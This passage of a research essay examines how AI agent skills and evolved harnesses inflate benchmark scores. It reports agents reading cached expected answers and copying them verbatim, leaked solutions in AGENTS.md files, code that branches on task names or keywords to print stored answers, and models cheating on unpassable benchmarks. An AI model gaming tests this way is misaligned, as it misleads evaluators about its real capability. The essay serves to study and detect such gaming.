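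Detailed feedback may also be less useful than it seems. Zhao and colleagues let agents that learned from failures see the verifier's verdicts, scores and task-specific comments. The agents understood their failures better but improved only slightly on unseen tasks. If that holds for other models, a generator would learn almost as much reusable know-how without seeing the verifier's messages.

### ForgeCode's AGENTS.md files

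An answer can reach a model through a file that isn't formally a skill. Terminal-Bench found downloaded solutions in AGENTS.md in several of the coding agent ForgeCode's runs on version 2.0 of the benchmark. AGENTS.md loads automatically, so the model has its contents from the start, whereas an agent may never open an installed skill.

*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), from the research blog DebugML, reports that the files contained literal answers and a note on why an earlier attempt had failed. A download alone doesn't easily explain the note, because a solution posted online would be unlikely to mention a failed attempt by ForgeCode. Unless the failure came earlier in the same run, someone or something carried the result of one run into the instructions for another. Both explanations could be right, since the answers may have been downloaded in some runs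 and carried over from earlier runs in others.

ForgeCode's developers instead attribute their scores to the software around the model. In *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)*, they describe going from about 25% to 78.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro through changes such as stopping the agent from asking questions that nobody was there to answer and forcing it to keep a task list. Google had reported 68.5% for the same model, and the developers credit their software with the difference.

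ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 2)* reports 81.8% with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and describes a mandatory check of the finished work as the biggest single improvement. Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 mentions AGENTS.md. Tushar (2026) published them on 3 and 16 March, before DebugML's post, so they are not replies to it.

The changes the developers describe are plausible, and some probably helped. But some runs also had access to the solution, so the rise in the score doesn't show how much the changes helped. Terminal-Bench didn't say how many runs it rescored, so there is no way to tell how much of the 81.8% came from better software and how much from downloaded answers.

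### A perfect score from cached results

A skill's directory can leak answers even if nobody wrote them into the skill. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts and keeps the versions that score better. In early runs, the agents could open files, and the skill directory still contained results from previous evaluations.

The agents learned to use them. In the run that Wahi reconstructs from the logs, the agent worked normally for eleven steps, found the task ambiguous and started looking through its working folder. It then did the following:

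1. It listed the contents of the skill directory.
2. It noticed the cached result files.
3. It opened them.
4. It found the expected answer for the current case.
5. It gave that answer word for word.

The agent's recorded reasoning includes the sentence "We will output this exact string." The agent did not need an instruction in the skill to go to the files.

The runs that used the cached answers passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis set. Wahi then deleted the cached files, removed the agent's file tools and ran the same skill again, and it passed 32 of the 47 (68.1%). Five other test suites showed the same pattern. The September 2026 paper identifies the models only as two tiers of one proprietary family.

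| Test suite | Passed with cached answers | Passed in the clean run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 of 47 | 32 of 47 | 31.9 points |
| Scope misclassification | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 64.7 points |
| Deliverables language | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 29.4 points |
| Template completeness | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16.7 points |
| Co-employment risk | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 21.1 points |
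| Policy placement | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 11.1 points |

The gap is good evidence of leakage but an imprecise measure of its size, because the clean runs removed the agents' file tools as well as the cached answers. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt required the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open, and all four passed after Wahi changed the instructions. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect missing tools. Each figure also comes from a single run, and repeating a suite typically changed the result by up to one case, which would be enough to account for the difference on policy placement.

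A mistake in the contract-analysis suite exposed the leak. One case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent without the stored answer should fail the case and score at most 46 of 47. The agents with access to the cached files passed it, so they must have seen the expected answer.

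Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. Checking the planted case itself would be better still, because an agent could copy that answer and make mistakes elsewhere, and its imperfect total would not raise suspicion. The required answer also has to be one that an agent won't give by accident. A full stop is slightly risky, because an agent that reports errors indiscriminately might flag it. For the invoices, an evaluator could add a case with a deliberately wrong expected total, such as 51,902.77. Any agent that reported exactly that figure would almost certainly have read it somewhere.

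Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. According to NIST, they created "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, so that a pass indicated cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

An unpassable case can catch an agent that reads expected outputs from tests, cached results or error messages, but not a skill that stores the answer from an honest source run. An honest agent never passes the unpassable case, so there is no successful run to distil into a skill and no false total to copy. The skills for the ordinary cases could still all contain their correct answers. An evaluator who wants to rule out stored answers has to change the tasks or inspect the skills.

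### Constants, worked examples and reference tables

A skill can contain exact values that are not stored answers. Wahi distinguishes values that belong to the subject from values that belong to the test cases. A limit on contract length taken from a published standard would still be correct if someone replaced every test case, but the same limit inferred from three failed cases might not be. The two rules could have identical wording, so an auditor has to find out where the number came from.

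Whether a physical constant passes this test depends on the task. A skill for engineering calculations can give gravitational acceleration as 9.81 metres per second squared, because that is a fact about the Earth and agents need it for many tasks. But if the task is to estimate gravity from a file of pendulum measurements, and the verifier accepts anything between 9.76 and 9.86, an agent can submit the skill's value and pass without using the measurements. The same agent would fail if the evaluator substituted measurements from the Moon, where the value is about 1.62.

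General knowledge can therefore still be the very thing that the agent is supposed to work out.

Worked examples can also store answers. A generator that uses the March invoices and their total as its example has stored the answer, even if the section is meant to teach a method. It could teach the rule about duplicates just as well with three invented invoices, one for 100 euros and two copies of another for 250, where the correct total is 350.

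Wahi's system requires examples to use placeholders for names, identifiers and dates, and to rebuild the pattern of a case instead of quoting it. A reviewing model also rejects any added text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. This check should catch a copied contract clause but not a copied total, which is only one word long.

Public reference tables are harder to judge. To convert the March invoices into euros, the agent needs an exchange rate for each date. A skill that includes the published March rates doesn't contain the total, and any accountant could look the rates up. If the task expects the agent to obtain the rates itself, the table saves it some work, and the table will be out of date in April. That makes it a source of overfitting, but the agent still has to remove the duplicates and add up the invoices.

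The table does leak answers if it lists the outcomes that the agent has to predict. Suppose a task provides economic data up to 2024 and asks for a forecast of growth in 2025. The official figure for 2025 is public and would remain true if someone replaced every test case, so it passes Wahi's test even though it is the answer to the task. In tasks built on published data, *SkillBuffBench* deals with this risk by separating the outcomes from the inputs before the run and keeping the outcome files out of the agent's environment. A skill that contained the figures would give the agent access to them anyway.

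Published answers also have a legitimate use in checking a method. OpenSkill's pipeline searches for reference values and for published examples with known inputs and outputs, and its checking model uses them to test what the skill produces. This becomes leakage if a published example is also the scored task, which can happen even if the generator never opens a benchmark file. An auditor can check for this by comparing the inputs of each published example with those of the scored task.

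## Skills that recognise the benchmark task

A skill that contains only March's total fails on every other month. A generator can hide this weakness by adding a condition so that the agent gives the stored total only on the March task. This is called branching on a task identifier. A script or instruction checks which task the agent is facing and switches to a prepared solution if it finds a match. The identifier may be the task's name, its directory, a distinctive phrase in the prompt, or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes whenever the contents do).

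```python
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: branch on a task identifier
import os
if os.path.basename(os.getcwd()) == "invoice-total-march":
    print("48216.50")
else:
    print(total_without_duplicates("invoices.csv"))
```

The last line runs a real method. If that method passes 60% of runs on any month's invoices, the skill scores 100% on the March task and 60% on April's. An evaluator who tested only April would see a decent skill and nothing suspicious.

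Choosing a skill by the kind of work is legitimate and necessary, and agents do it mainly by reading the skills' descriptions. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* recommends wording these around what the user wants to achieve, and Anthropic advises skill authors to include key terms. A description such as "use for totalling invoices that may contain duplicates" distinguishes invoices from PDF forms but applies to invoices from any month.

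The boundary is less clear when an author tunes a skill's description to particular prompts. If the skill fails to load for a test prompt, the easy fix is to copy a word from that prompt into the description. Agent Skills calls this overfitting and recommends naming the general category instead.

### Renaming the task, then changing its content

Two changes to the task separate legitimate routing from recognition. The evaluator first renames the task and its directory and rewords the prompt, but keeps the invoices. The evaluator then restores the original name and wording and substitutes new invoices. In the invented example, four kinds of skill would give four different patterns:

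| Skill | Original task | New name, same invoices | Same name, new invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Method plus a branch on the name | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Method plus a branch on a file fingerprint | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Stored answer with no branch | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Renaming the invoice file does not expose a fingerprint check, because the file's contents stay the same. Reordering its rows would expose the check, because that changes the fingerprint but not the total.

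These patterns are only this clear with enough runs. A skill that passes 60% of the time has an 8% chance of passing five runs in a row, which would make it look as if it always passes. Renaming can also break a skill that doesn't recognise the task but depends on a certain file name, so it helps to change the task's name and the names of its input files separately.

*SkillEvolBench* (2026) uses a related design. Its 180 tasks form families of six that share a procedure but vary in wording, failure modes and setting, and each family includes an adversarial task that tests whether the skill resists shortcuts. A low score on that task would suggest that the skill relies on a shortcut, but showing that the task's name triggered it would require a separate renaming test.

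### The virtualhome-agent-planning skill

One published skill is hard to classify. In the SkillsBench task virtualhome-agent-planning, the agent has to write plans that a planning library can read. SkillEvolver's first skill contained instructions to run a planning program from the command line, which produces plans in the right format. But the agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, didn't load the skill. They wrote plans by hand in the style of an example in the prompt, which the library rejected with a UPException error.

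SkillEvolver then rewrote the skill's description to name the SkillsBench task and warn about the error, but left the body unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report that agents now used the skill in all five runs and that the score rose from 0.0 to 1.0.

This is arguably legitimate routing, because the skill already contained a general method that the agents weren't using. Unused skills are a common problem. When Li and colleagues audited 12 runs with self-generated skills in Codex and Gemini CLI, they found that in 10 the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills. After examining the ten tasks where human-written skills helped most, they recommended, among other things, making the description "so task-specific" that the agent matches it on the first scan. A matching name also doesn't prove much by itself, because their own prompt for self-generated skills suggests naming the folder after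 the task, with "-skill" added.

The argument against the rewritten description is that it identifies a benchmark task in the one part of the skill that the agent always sees. Someone with the same kind of planning problem outside SkillsBench would not mention that task, so the skill might again go unused. The rewrite is also close to the fix that Agent Skills warns against, and under SkillEvolver's own audit rules, a description that borrows a noun from the training task is a critical defect.

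The two readings concern different parts of the score. Let $t$ be the share of runs in which the agent loads the skill, $a$ the pass rate when it does, and $b$ the pass rate when it doesn't. The score is

$$s = ta + (1-t)b.$$

If $t$, the share of runs that loaded the skill, and $b$ were both 0 at first, the score was 0. With $t = 1$ and $a = 1$, the score is 1, and the whole gain came from $t$. Zhang and colleagues' held-out scoring is good evidence that $a$ doesn't depend on a stored answer. But the training and scored versions belong to the same SkillsBench task, so a description that names the task suits both. If agents loaded the skill for only two in five similar problems elsewhere, its score there would be 0.4, even with a perfect method.

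This skill therefore doesn't branch to a prepared solution, and "cheating" is the wrong word for it. The rate at which agents load it may still be overfitted to the benchmark. The name in its description could only have helped if it matched something the agent could see, such as a directory or a phrase in the prompt, and the warning about the error may have been enough to get the skill loaded. Testing the description without the name would show whether the name mattered. A fuller test would follow Agent Skills' advice to try about 20 prompts several times each, including some that share vocabulary with the skill but need something else. The case has little effect on SkillEvolver's overall result, since one task in 83 can contribute at most 1.2 points to the average lift of 27 points.

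### Keyword dispatch

A script can recognise a task without containing the task's name. In keyword dispatch, the script checks the prompt for a series of words that together identify the task.

```python
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: keyword dispatch
if "invoice" in prompt and "duplicate" in prompt and "March" in prompt:
    print("48216.50")
```

Any of these words could appear in a legitimate skill, and a search for the task's name would find nothing. Picking out one of SkillsBench's 87 tasks takes $\log_2 87 \approx 6.4$ bits, so seven yes-or-no tests would be enough if each split the remaining tasks in half. A single test for a rare word might also be enough to identify the task.

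SkillEvolver's auditor looks for scripts with three or more branches on keywords in the task description. Taken literally, that rule would miss the snippet above, which puts all three tests into one branch. It could also flag a harmless script that chooses between separate readers for CSV, Excel and PDF files. The difference is that the snippet's branch supplies the answer, while a file reader still leaves the agent to do the task. Rewording the prompt helps to tell the two apart, because replacing "duplicate" with "repeated" would disable the snippet without making the task harder.

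Keyword dispatch doesn't require code. A SKILL.md file can include the instruction "if the task mentions duplicate invoices from March, report 48,216.50", and the agent will do the matching itself.

### An ALFWorld controller that never calls the model

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that uses keyword dispatch on a much larger scale. The paper studies harness evolution, in which one model repeatedly rewrites the prompts, skills, tools and code around another model to raise that model's score on a set of search tasks. In one experiment, a framework named Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve the harness of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

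The original harness won none of the 50 search games, and the evolved one won all of them. Its code had grown from 66 lines to 503 and contained:

- a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, with mugs, for example, at the coffee machine or on a countertop;
- text patterns that match the fixed wording of ALFWorld's task descriptions;
- a chain of keyword tests that sends the player to the fridge if the task contains "cool", the microwave for "heat" and the sink for "clean".

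The program chose every action by these rules and never called Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the score of 100% doesn't measure how well the model can play with a better harness.

The program also won 93.3% of held-out games, so it wasn't simply replaying stored games, although the held-out games share ALFWorld's objects, rules and phrasing with the search games. It has a rule for cooling even though the search games included no cooling tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 may have written prior knowledge of this well-known benchmark into the harness. If so, a generator can add benchmark-specific material absent from its source runs, and restricting its file access wouldn't prevent this.

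The experiment was meant to improve an agent built around a language model, but the program's rules depend on the wording of one game. An instruction such as "Chill the tomato" contains none of the three keywords the rules look for. It is fair to object that the program does the chores, and that knowing where people keep mugs is know-how. It would be an excellent and very cheap solution for somebody who only wanted to win ALFWorld games.

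Phrase recognition was more blatant on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option was that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this was always the right answer. Meta-Harness wrote code to find the phrase and return that option without calling the model. Two other frameworks found the same shortcut. AHE put it in the system prompt, and SkillOpt, which edits only a skill document, made the option the agent's "working default". With the harness that Meta-Harness evolved for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the phrase, but only 22 of the other 71.

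### Dividing a gain into O, T and G

Ding and colleagues divide each gain into three parts: overfitting (O), test-time scaling (T), which is the benefit of simply using more computation per task, and a remainder that may generalise (G). Let $H_0$ be the original harness, $\hat H$ the evolved one, and $S$ the score on the search tasks. The method needs two more versions. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example ten attempts and a majority vote if the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness with every detected shortcut disabled. Then

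$$
\begin{aligned}
O &= S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}),\\
T &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0),\\
G &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The three parts add up to the total gain, $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$. An AI agent carries out the analysis. It first runs a significance test and stops if the gain could be noise. Otherwise, it proposes how to match the computation and which shortcuts to disable, and a person reviews both decisions. Shortcuts include constant answers, lookup tables, string matching and subtler rules fitted to how the benchmark's tasks were built.

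For example, Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by 27.1 points on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, equivalent to solving 13 more tasks. One rule in the new harness warned the agent whenever a patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful patches in the search set were usually small. Disabling that rule lowered the score by the equivalent of 3 tasks (O = 23%). Giving the original harness as much computation as the new one raised its score by the equivalent of 3 tasks (T = 23%). The remaining 7 (G = 54%) came from changes that would be useful in any repository, such as telling the agent when an edit had failed to modify any file.

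Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and framework, and 21 had significant gains. Averaging their percentages by benchmark gives a very uneven picture:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative generation) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
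| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The overall figure of 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, and it would be a mistake to apply it to generated skills in general. SkillOpt provides the closest evidence on skills. It had three significant gains, for which O was 88% on LiveMath, 44% on ALFWorld and 0% on SWE-bench Verified. SkillOpt's ALFWorld skill contains the same kind of location rules as the controller, written as advice to the agent, including a remark about how an earlier run "lost" the lettuce task.

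The reviewers can disable only the shortcuts that they find and can separate from the rest of the harness, so O is a lower bound and G is an upper bound. G was 100% in three of the SWE-bench settings, but in two of those the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

O also depends on what the reviewers count as a shortcut. For the ALFWorld controller, they counted the location table and the chore rules as shortcuts, so O was 100%. A reviewer who considered "microwaves heat food" ordinary household knowledge would leave that rule in place and report a smaller O.

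## Paths and numbers carried over from the source run

A skill can depend on its source task even if it has no check that identifies that task. The generator may write down a folder, a column number or a threshold from the source run as if every similar task had the same one. Such a source-run assumption usually isn't cheating, but it can make the skill useless or even harmful on the next task.

Lin and colleagues found assumptions carried over from the source run in some of the 50 packages that MUSE wrote for 47 SkillsBench tasks, though they don't say how many. A single successful run shows what worked, but not which details were necessary. If the March invoices were in a folder called /data, in date order, with a total below 50,000 euros, a reader can't tell from the record which of these facts will still be true in April.

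MUSE's checks are unlikely to catch the problem. MUSE runs unit tests when a skill includes them, but 90% of its packages contain only SKILL.md. For those, it relies on trial execution and the record of the source run, and any assumption taken from that run will match the record.

A false assumption in a skill may cause an agent to fail a task it could have done unaided. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a loaded skill can influence an agent's planning, its choice of tools and tests, and its decision to stop.

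### Four kinds of assumption

| Kind | Real convention | Accident of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Location or file name | The instruction file is called SKILL.md | The invoices were in /data/invoices_march.csv |
| Schema or column position | A published dataset has documented fields | The amount was in the fourth column |
| Numerical range or tuned parameter | A regulator sets a limit | A setting happened to work once |
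| Decision rule | Convert amounts to one currency before adding them | Leave a field empty if the description doesn't mention it |

A path can be a convention in one setting but not in others. MUSE's sandbox, for example, puts uploaded files in /sandbox/inputs/. A skill that relied on this folder could work on every task MUSE attempts but fail when a different agent loaded it. Wrong paths tend to produce an error message, which lets the agent look for the file, unless an old file with the expected name is still there.

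In the task flink-query, the agent writes a program that processes logs from Google's computing clusters. MUSE's skill covers how to parse the logs and how to extend AppBase, a class in the project's code. The parsing instructions would be useful to anyone working with those logs, but the AppBase instructions would be useful only to someone working on that project.

Column positions are more dangerous, because a wrong one may not cause an error. If April's invoice file has a new tax column before the amount, a script that sums the fourth column will add up the taxes instead of the amounts and report a plausible total. The auditor in SkillEvolver therefore flags scripts that use a fixed column, sheet or key without first checking which ones the file contains.

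In a SKILL.md file, a number specific to one system would look as official as an established convention. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a ventilation system that opened its dampers further when carbon dioxide passed 750 and then 900 parts per million. The Danish Working Environment Authority's threshold is 1,000. A skill could reasonably include the authority's figure for the workplaces it covers, but 750 and 900 are switching points in one control scheme.

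Decision rules are the hardest kind to spot because they may contain no name or number. For example, a rule that drops repeated invoice numbers works if all of March's invoices came from one supplier, since a repeated number then meant a duplicate. But two suppliers may both issue an invoice numbered 1001, and the rule would delete a genuine one.

### hvac-control and the noisy calibration

The clearest case of a harmful number-fitting procedure is hvac-control, a task in which the agent controls the temperature of a simulated heating system. In the July 2026 results, MUSE with GPT-5.5 scored 80% without a skill and 20% with the skill it had written for itself, the largest drop that any of its own skills caused.

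The task calls for a proportional-integral (PI) controller. The proportional part reacts to the current error, the gap between the target temperature and the measured one. The integral part reacts to the error that has built up over time. How strongly each part reacts is its gain. Under proportional control alone, some error always remains. If $K$ is the eventual temperature rise per unit of heating and $K_p$ is the proportional gain, a disturbance of size $d$ leaves an error of

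$$e = \frac{d}{1+KK_p}.$$

When $KK_p=8$, a three-degree disturbance leaves an error of a third of a degree. A higher gain would shrink this error, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain that it would also reduce the stability margin, the room left before the temperature starts to swing out of control. The integral part removes the remaining error without an extreme proportional gain.

Measurements of a laboratory heater in *ARTGEL* (2026) show that raising the gain of a proportional controller reduces the error but can cause oscillation. With a target of 34°C and proportional control only, the heater settled 1.8 degrees off at a gain of 10 and 0.8 degrees off at a gain of 30. At a gain of 60, it responded quickly but oscillated, because the heat took time to register and the controller overcorrected.

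Choosing suitable gains for a controller requires knowing how strongly the system responds to heating. MUSE's skill included a routine for estimating this from a calibration window, a stretch of temperature readings. The window and the routine suited the noise in the source run. The readings varied in fresh runs, and Lin and colleagues report that the routine sometimes produced gains outside the verifier's stability margin.

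A simplified, invented example shows how this happens. A controller checks a room at regular intervals, with enough time between checks for the temperature to settle. Each time, it changes the heater by the amount that it expects will remove the whole error. One extra unit of heating really warms the room by $G = 1.0$ degree, but the controller uses an estimate, $\hat G$. If the current error is $e$, the controller adds $e/\hat G$ units of heating, and the next error is

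$$e_{\text{next}} = e\left(1-\frac{G}{\hat G}\right).$$

Suppose the room starts 2 degrees too cold. Positive numbers in the table mean too cold, and negative numbers too hot.

| Estimate $\hat G$ | Start | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 4.5 | −6.8 |

A controller that underestimates the room's response adds too much heat, then takes too much away. At an estimate of 0.6 the swings die out, but below 0.5 each swing is larger than the one before.

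Sensor noise alone can produce such an estimate. Suppose the calibration routine raises the heating by one unit and compares the average of $n$ readings before the change with the average of $n$ readings after the room has settled. If each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the standard deviation of the estimate is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

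With two readings on each side, this is 0.5 degrees, and the estimate falls below the danger point of 0.5 about 16% of the time. With fifty readings on each side, it is 0.1 degrees, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

The two-reading window would still work in 84% of runs. If the source run was one of them, its calibration would succeed and the generator would record the short window as part of the method. The run would contain no evidence that the window fails in the other 16%.

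This fault can appear even on the source task, unlike a wrong file path, because the noise differs between runs. Lin and colleagues conclude that the recorded procedure was less robust than the trial and error the agent used without a skill. That is plausible, because an agent that relies on a recorded routine may stop after a bad first estimate that it could have corrected by adjusting the gains further.

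The size of the drop is much less certain. If each run was scored only as a pass or a fail, the scores mean four passes in five runs without the skill and one in five with it. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.21, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. Lin and colleagues also chose this task because it had the largest drop among the 47, and the most extreme result in a group is usually partly due to luck.

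Their explanation also doesn't quite fit the score. They say the bad gains occurred "occasionally", but four of the five runs failed. If bad gains caused a quarter of runs to fail, four or more failures in five would happen less than 2% of the time. Either the bad gains were more common than "occasionally" suggests, or chance or some other fault contributed. The mechanism makes sense and matches what control engineers know about gains, so it is better supported than the 60-point drop.

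The human-written skills for the same task give more cautious instructions for calibration. Agent Skills' *Excitation Signal Design for System Identification* recommends at least 10 to 20 samples per time constant, which is the time the system takes to complete about 63% of its response. It bases the length of the test on whether the output has settled, so the length varies with the system instead of being a fixed number of seconds.

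ClawHub's *IMC Tuning Rules for PI/PID Controllers* then computes the proportional gain as

$$K_p=\frac{\tau}{K\lambda},$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant and $\lambda$ is how quickly the designer wants the controlled system to respond. An estimate of $K$ that is half the true value doubles the gain, which is the same error as in the example above. The skill recommends a larger $\lambda$, and so a gentler controller, when the readings are noisy.

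A third skill, Open Skill Index's *Using scipy.optimize.curve_fit for Parameter Estimation*, uses a fitting function that also returns a covariance matrix, which an agent can use to judge how uncertain the estimates are before relying on them.

### court-form-filling and a rule without a number

SkillEvolver's court-form-filling case shows how a decision rule can do harm. A rule learned from a medical form, to leave fields empty if the case description didn't mention them, failed on a small-claims form. The agent passed 4 of 4 runs without the skill and 0 of 5 with it.

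The skill's technical advice did carry over, including how to tick a box in a PDF file and keep the pages in order. Only four of the verifier's 47 checks failed, all on boxes that needed a "no". One bad rule in the skill caused these failures, which reduced the score to zero.

A second round of revision used the same medical form, where the rule was right, and Zhang and colleagues report that this "baked the heuristic deeper". The revised skill also scored 0 of 5. More runs on that form could not have exposed the mistake. A generator needs a form on which the rule fails, so the paper suggests training on more than one domain.

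The audit would also have had trouble catching the rule. Most of its checks for overfitting look for borrowed names, fixed values and hardcoded columns, and this rule has none of them. Another check looks for instructions that the recorded runs don't support, but the runs on the medical form did support this one.

The score of 4 out of 4 may come from the medical form, because SkillEvolver uses four runs when it explores the training task but five when it scores skills on the held-out task. The case study doesn't specify which form the agent had. If it was the medical form, the comparison changes the form as well as the skill, and the agent might have failed some small-claims runs even without the skill. The four failed checks are better evidence against the rule, since they all match the mistake it would cause.

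### A human-written skill for the same two quarters

Human-written skills can also fit their tasks closely. In the SkillsBench task sec-financial-report, the agent analyses the share holdings that investment funds report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The task's human-written skill, 13f-analyzer, includes an example that compares holdings from the second and third quarters of 2025. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of an earlier, 84-task version of the benchmark, points out that these are the same two quarters the task covers.

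The skill doesn't contain the answer. In the copy at Playbooks' *13f-analyzer*, the quarters are arguments to a script:

```text
--quarter 2025-q3
--baseline_quarter 2025-q2
```

A user who wants a different comparison can change both values. The example gives away little, because the task already names the quarters and the example leaves blank the accession numbers, which identify the individual filings. Filling them in would give away much more, because finding them is part of the agent's work.

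If a generator had written the same example after one run, an auditor might flag the dates as leftovers from the source task. But the agent can replace them without changing the method, which is what matters. The dates still seem to conflict with SkillsBench's ban on task-specific constants, and using two quarters from another year would have avoided the problem.

The example also affects how to read claims that generated skills beat human-written ones. *SkillsBench Review* found that the task's own author had submitted every skill file it examined. The human-written skills were therefore made with the scored task in view rather than for general use. MUSE's skills were too, so comparing the two is weak evidence of which would work better on a related task. SkillEvolver generated its skills from a different version of each task, which makes their lead over the human-written skills more impressive.

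### Marking constants as invariant or parametric

The usual repair builds on SkillEvolver's distinction between invariant values, which a skill can state directly, and parametric values, which vary between tasks. For a parametric value, the skill should explain how to find or calculate it during the new task.

SkillEvolver's exploratory runs test whether the agent can manage without the recorded value. The auditor later checks any firm instruction that includes a parametric value. Each such instruction needs either a neighbouring instruction to derive the value again or evidence that the value is invariant.

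Here is the repair applied to one line of an invented heating-control skill:

```text
INVENTED EXAMPLE: one skill line

Before:
Heat at 50% for 60 seconds, estimate K and tau,
and set Kp = tau / (K * 30).

After:
Heat at a constant setting until the temperature levels off.
Fit K and tau, and keep recording while the standard error
of K is above 10%. Set Kp = tau / (K * lambda), starting
with lambda = tau. Use a larger lambda if readings are noisy.
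```

The formula for the gain is the same for all first-order systems, so the new line keeps it. The 60-second window and the 30-second response time suited one system, so the new line derives both from the data. The original line already calculated its gains at run time, much as MUSE's skill did, but the fixed window in that calculation was a weakness. An auditor therefore has to check the settings inside a procedure as well as the values it produces.

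The new line also contains a constant, the 10% limit, but the reason for it doesn't depend on the source run. In the invented room above, the controller became unstable only when its estimate was off by a factor of two, so an uncertainty of 10% leaves a wide margin. A different system or a stricter verifier might need a tighter limit.

Deciding which values are invariant is harder than rewriting the line, because a single run doesn't show whether a value can change. The generator can look for a reason outside the run that the value would be fixed, such as a published standard or a documented file format, or it can compare a second task. If the second task has a different value, the value is parametric, but a match doesn't prove that it is invariant, because two tasks from the same source may just happen to use the same value.

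Decision rules need a different fix because they may not contain a constant to mark. One option is to record the conditions under which a rule applies. *SkillOS* (2026) gives a geometry example in which one skill lists several ways to solve a problem and the prerequisites for each. For the court form, the corresponding line would be an instruction to check how the form treats questions that the description doesn't mention. But a generator that had seen only the medical form might not add that condition.

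### When general advice becomes too vague

Removing every specific detail can also ruin a skill. *SKILLREVISE* describes the two opposite failures as brittle shortcuts and advice too generic to guide the work. For example, "Check the data carefully" is too general to help an agent process an invoice file. *SkillForge* (2026) tries to avoid both failures by prompting its generator for patterns that apply to a type of task, not to one instance, and by including the instruction "Avoid generic advice."

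Skills written without task experience tend to add little. With GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench, *SKILLREVISE* reports 36.0% without skills and 39.5% with skills written in one attempt, a difference of three tasks out of 86. Zhang and colleagues cite 29.9% without skills and 32.0% with skills written from the task instructions alone. These results fit the objection but don't prove it, because a skill written in one attempt can be wrong as well as vague.

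A small detail can also decide a score. In the task pptx-reference-formatting, one of SkillEvolver's exploratory runs centred the slide titles and passed. That step appeared on line 634 of a 926-line record, and the generator left it out of the skill. All three scored runs then failed the check for centred titles. Zhang and colleagues attribute the omission to a method that concentrated on what the failed runs lacked, not to an attempt to make the skill more general. But a generator that removed too many details could lose the same step.

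The answer to the objection is that a skill can be general and still be detailed. These three invented lines all concern the column that holds the invoice amounts:

- "Read the fourth column."
- "Make sure you use the right column."
- "List the column headings, find the net, tax and gross amounts, and confirm on three rows that net plus tax equals gross."

The first line depends on one file, and the second gives no help. The third gives the agent more guidance than either, without using anything from March's data. It relies on the file listing all three amounts, so a careful author would add what to do if it doesn't.

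An agent that works out a value at run time may get it wrong. Suppose the agent picks the wrong column in 3% of files when it follows the third line, and that 10% of future files have a different layout from March's. If nothing else goes wrong, the third line succeeds on 97% of future files and the fixed column on 90%. But the fixed column always succeeds on the March file. A generator that keeps whichever version scores better on its source task would therefore keep the fixed column, even though it is worse for future files.

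A skill can often keep a recorded value without depending on it. *Trace2Skill* puts broadly useful procedure in SKILL.md and less common details in separate files. A skill could do the same with March's layout, describing it in a reference file as one known format and telling the agent to compare the headings before using it. The agent saves time if the headings match and otherwise falls back on the general method. This works well for paths and columns, which are easy to check, but less well for a tuned number such as a controller gain, because checking it may take as much work as recalculating it.

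## Skills that supply grading rules the task omits

A verifier may enforce an undisclosed grading rule, which is a requirement that the task prompt never mentions. If a skill states the rule, agents without the skill have to guess it, and much of the skill's lift can come from this disclosure rather than from know-how. This can happen even if the skill works on every task of its kind and contains no stored answer or anything left over from a source run.

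One example is the decimal comma that the invoice verifier required. A skill that recommends it makes the comparison with an agent without the skill unfair, because that agent can fail even with the correct total. This isn't cheating, because the skill doesn't contain the answer, or ordinary overfitting, because the rule holds every month.

### Three tasks in SkillsBench

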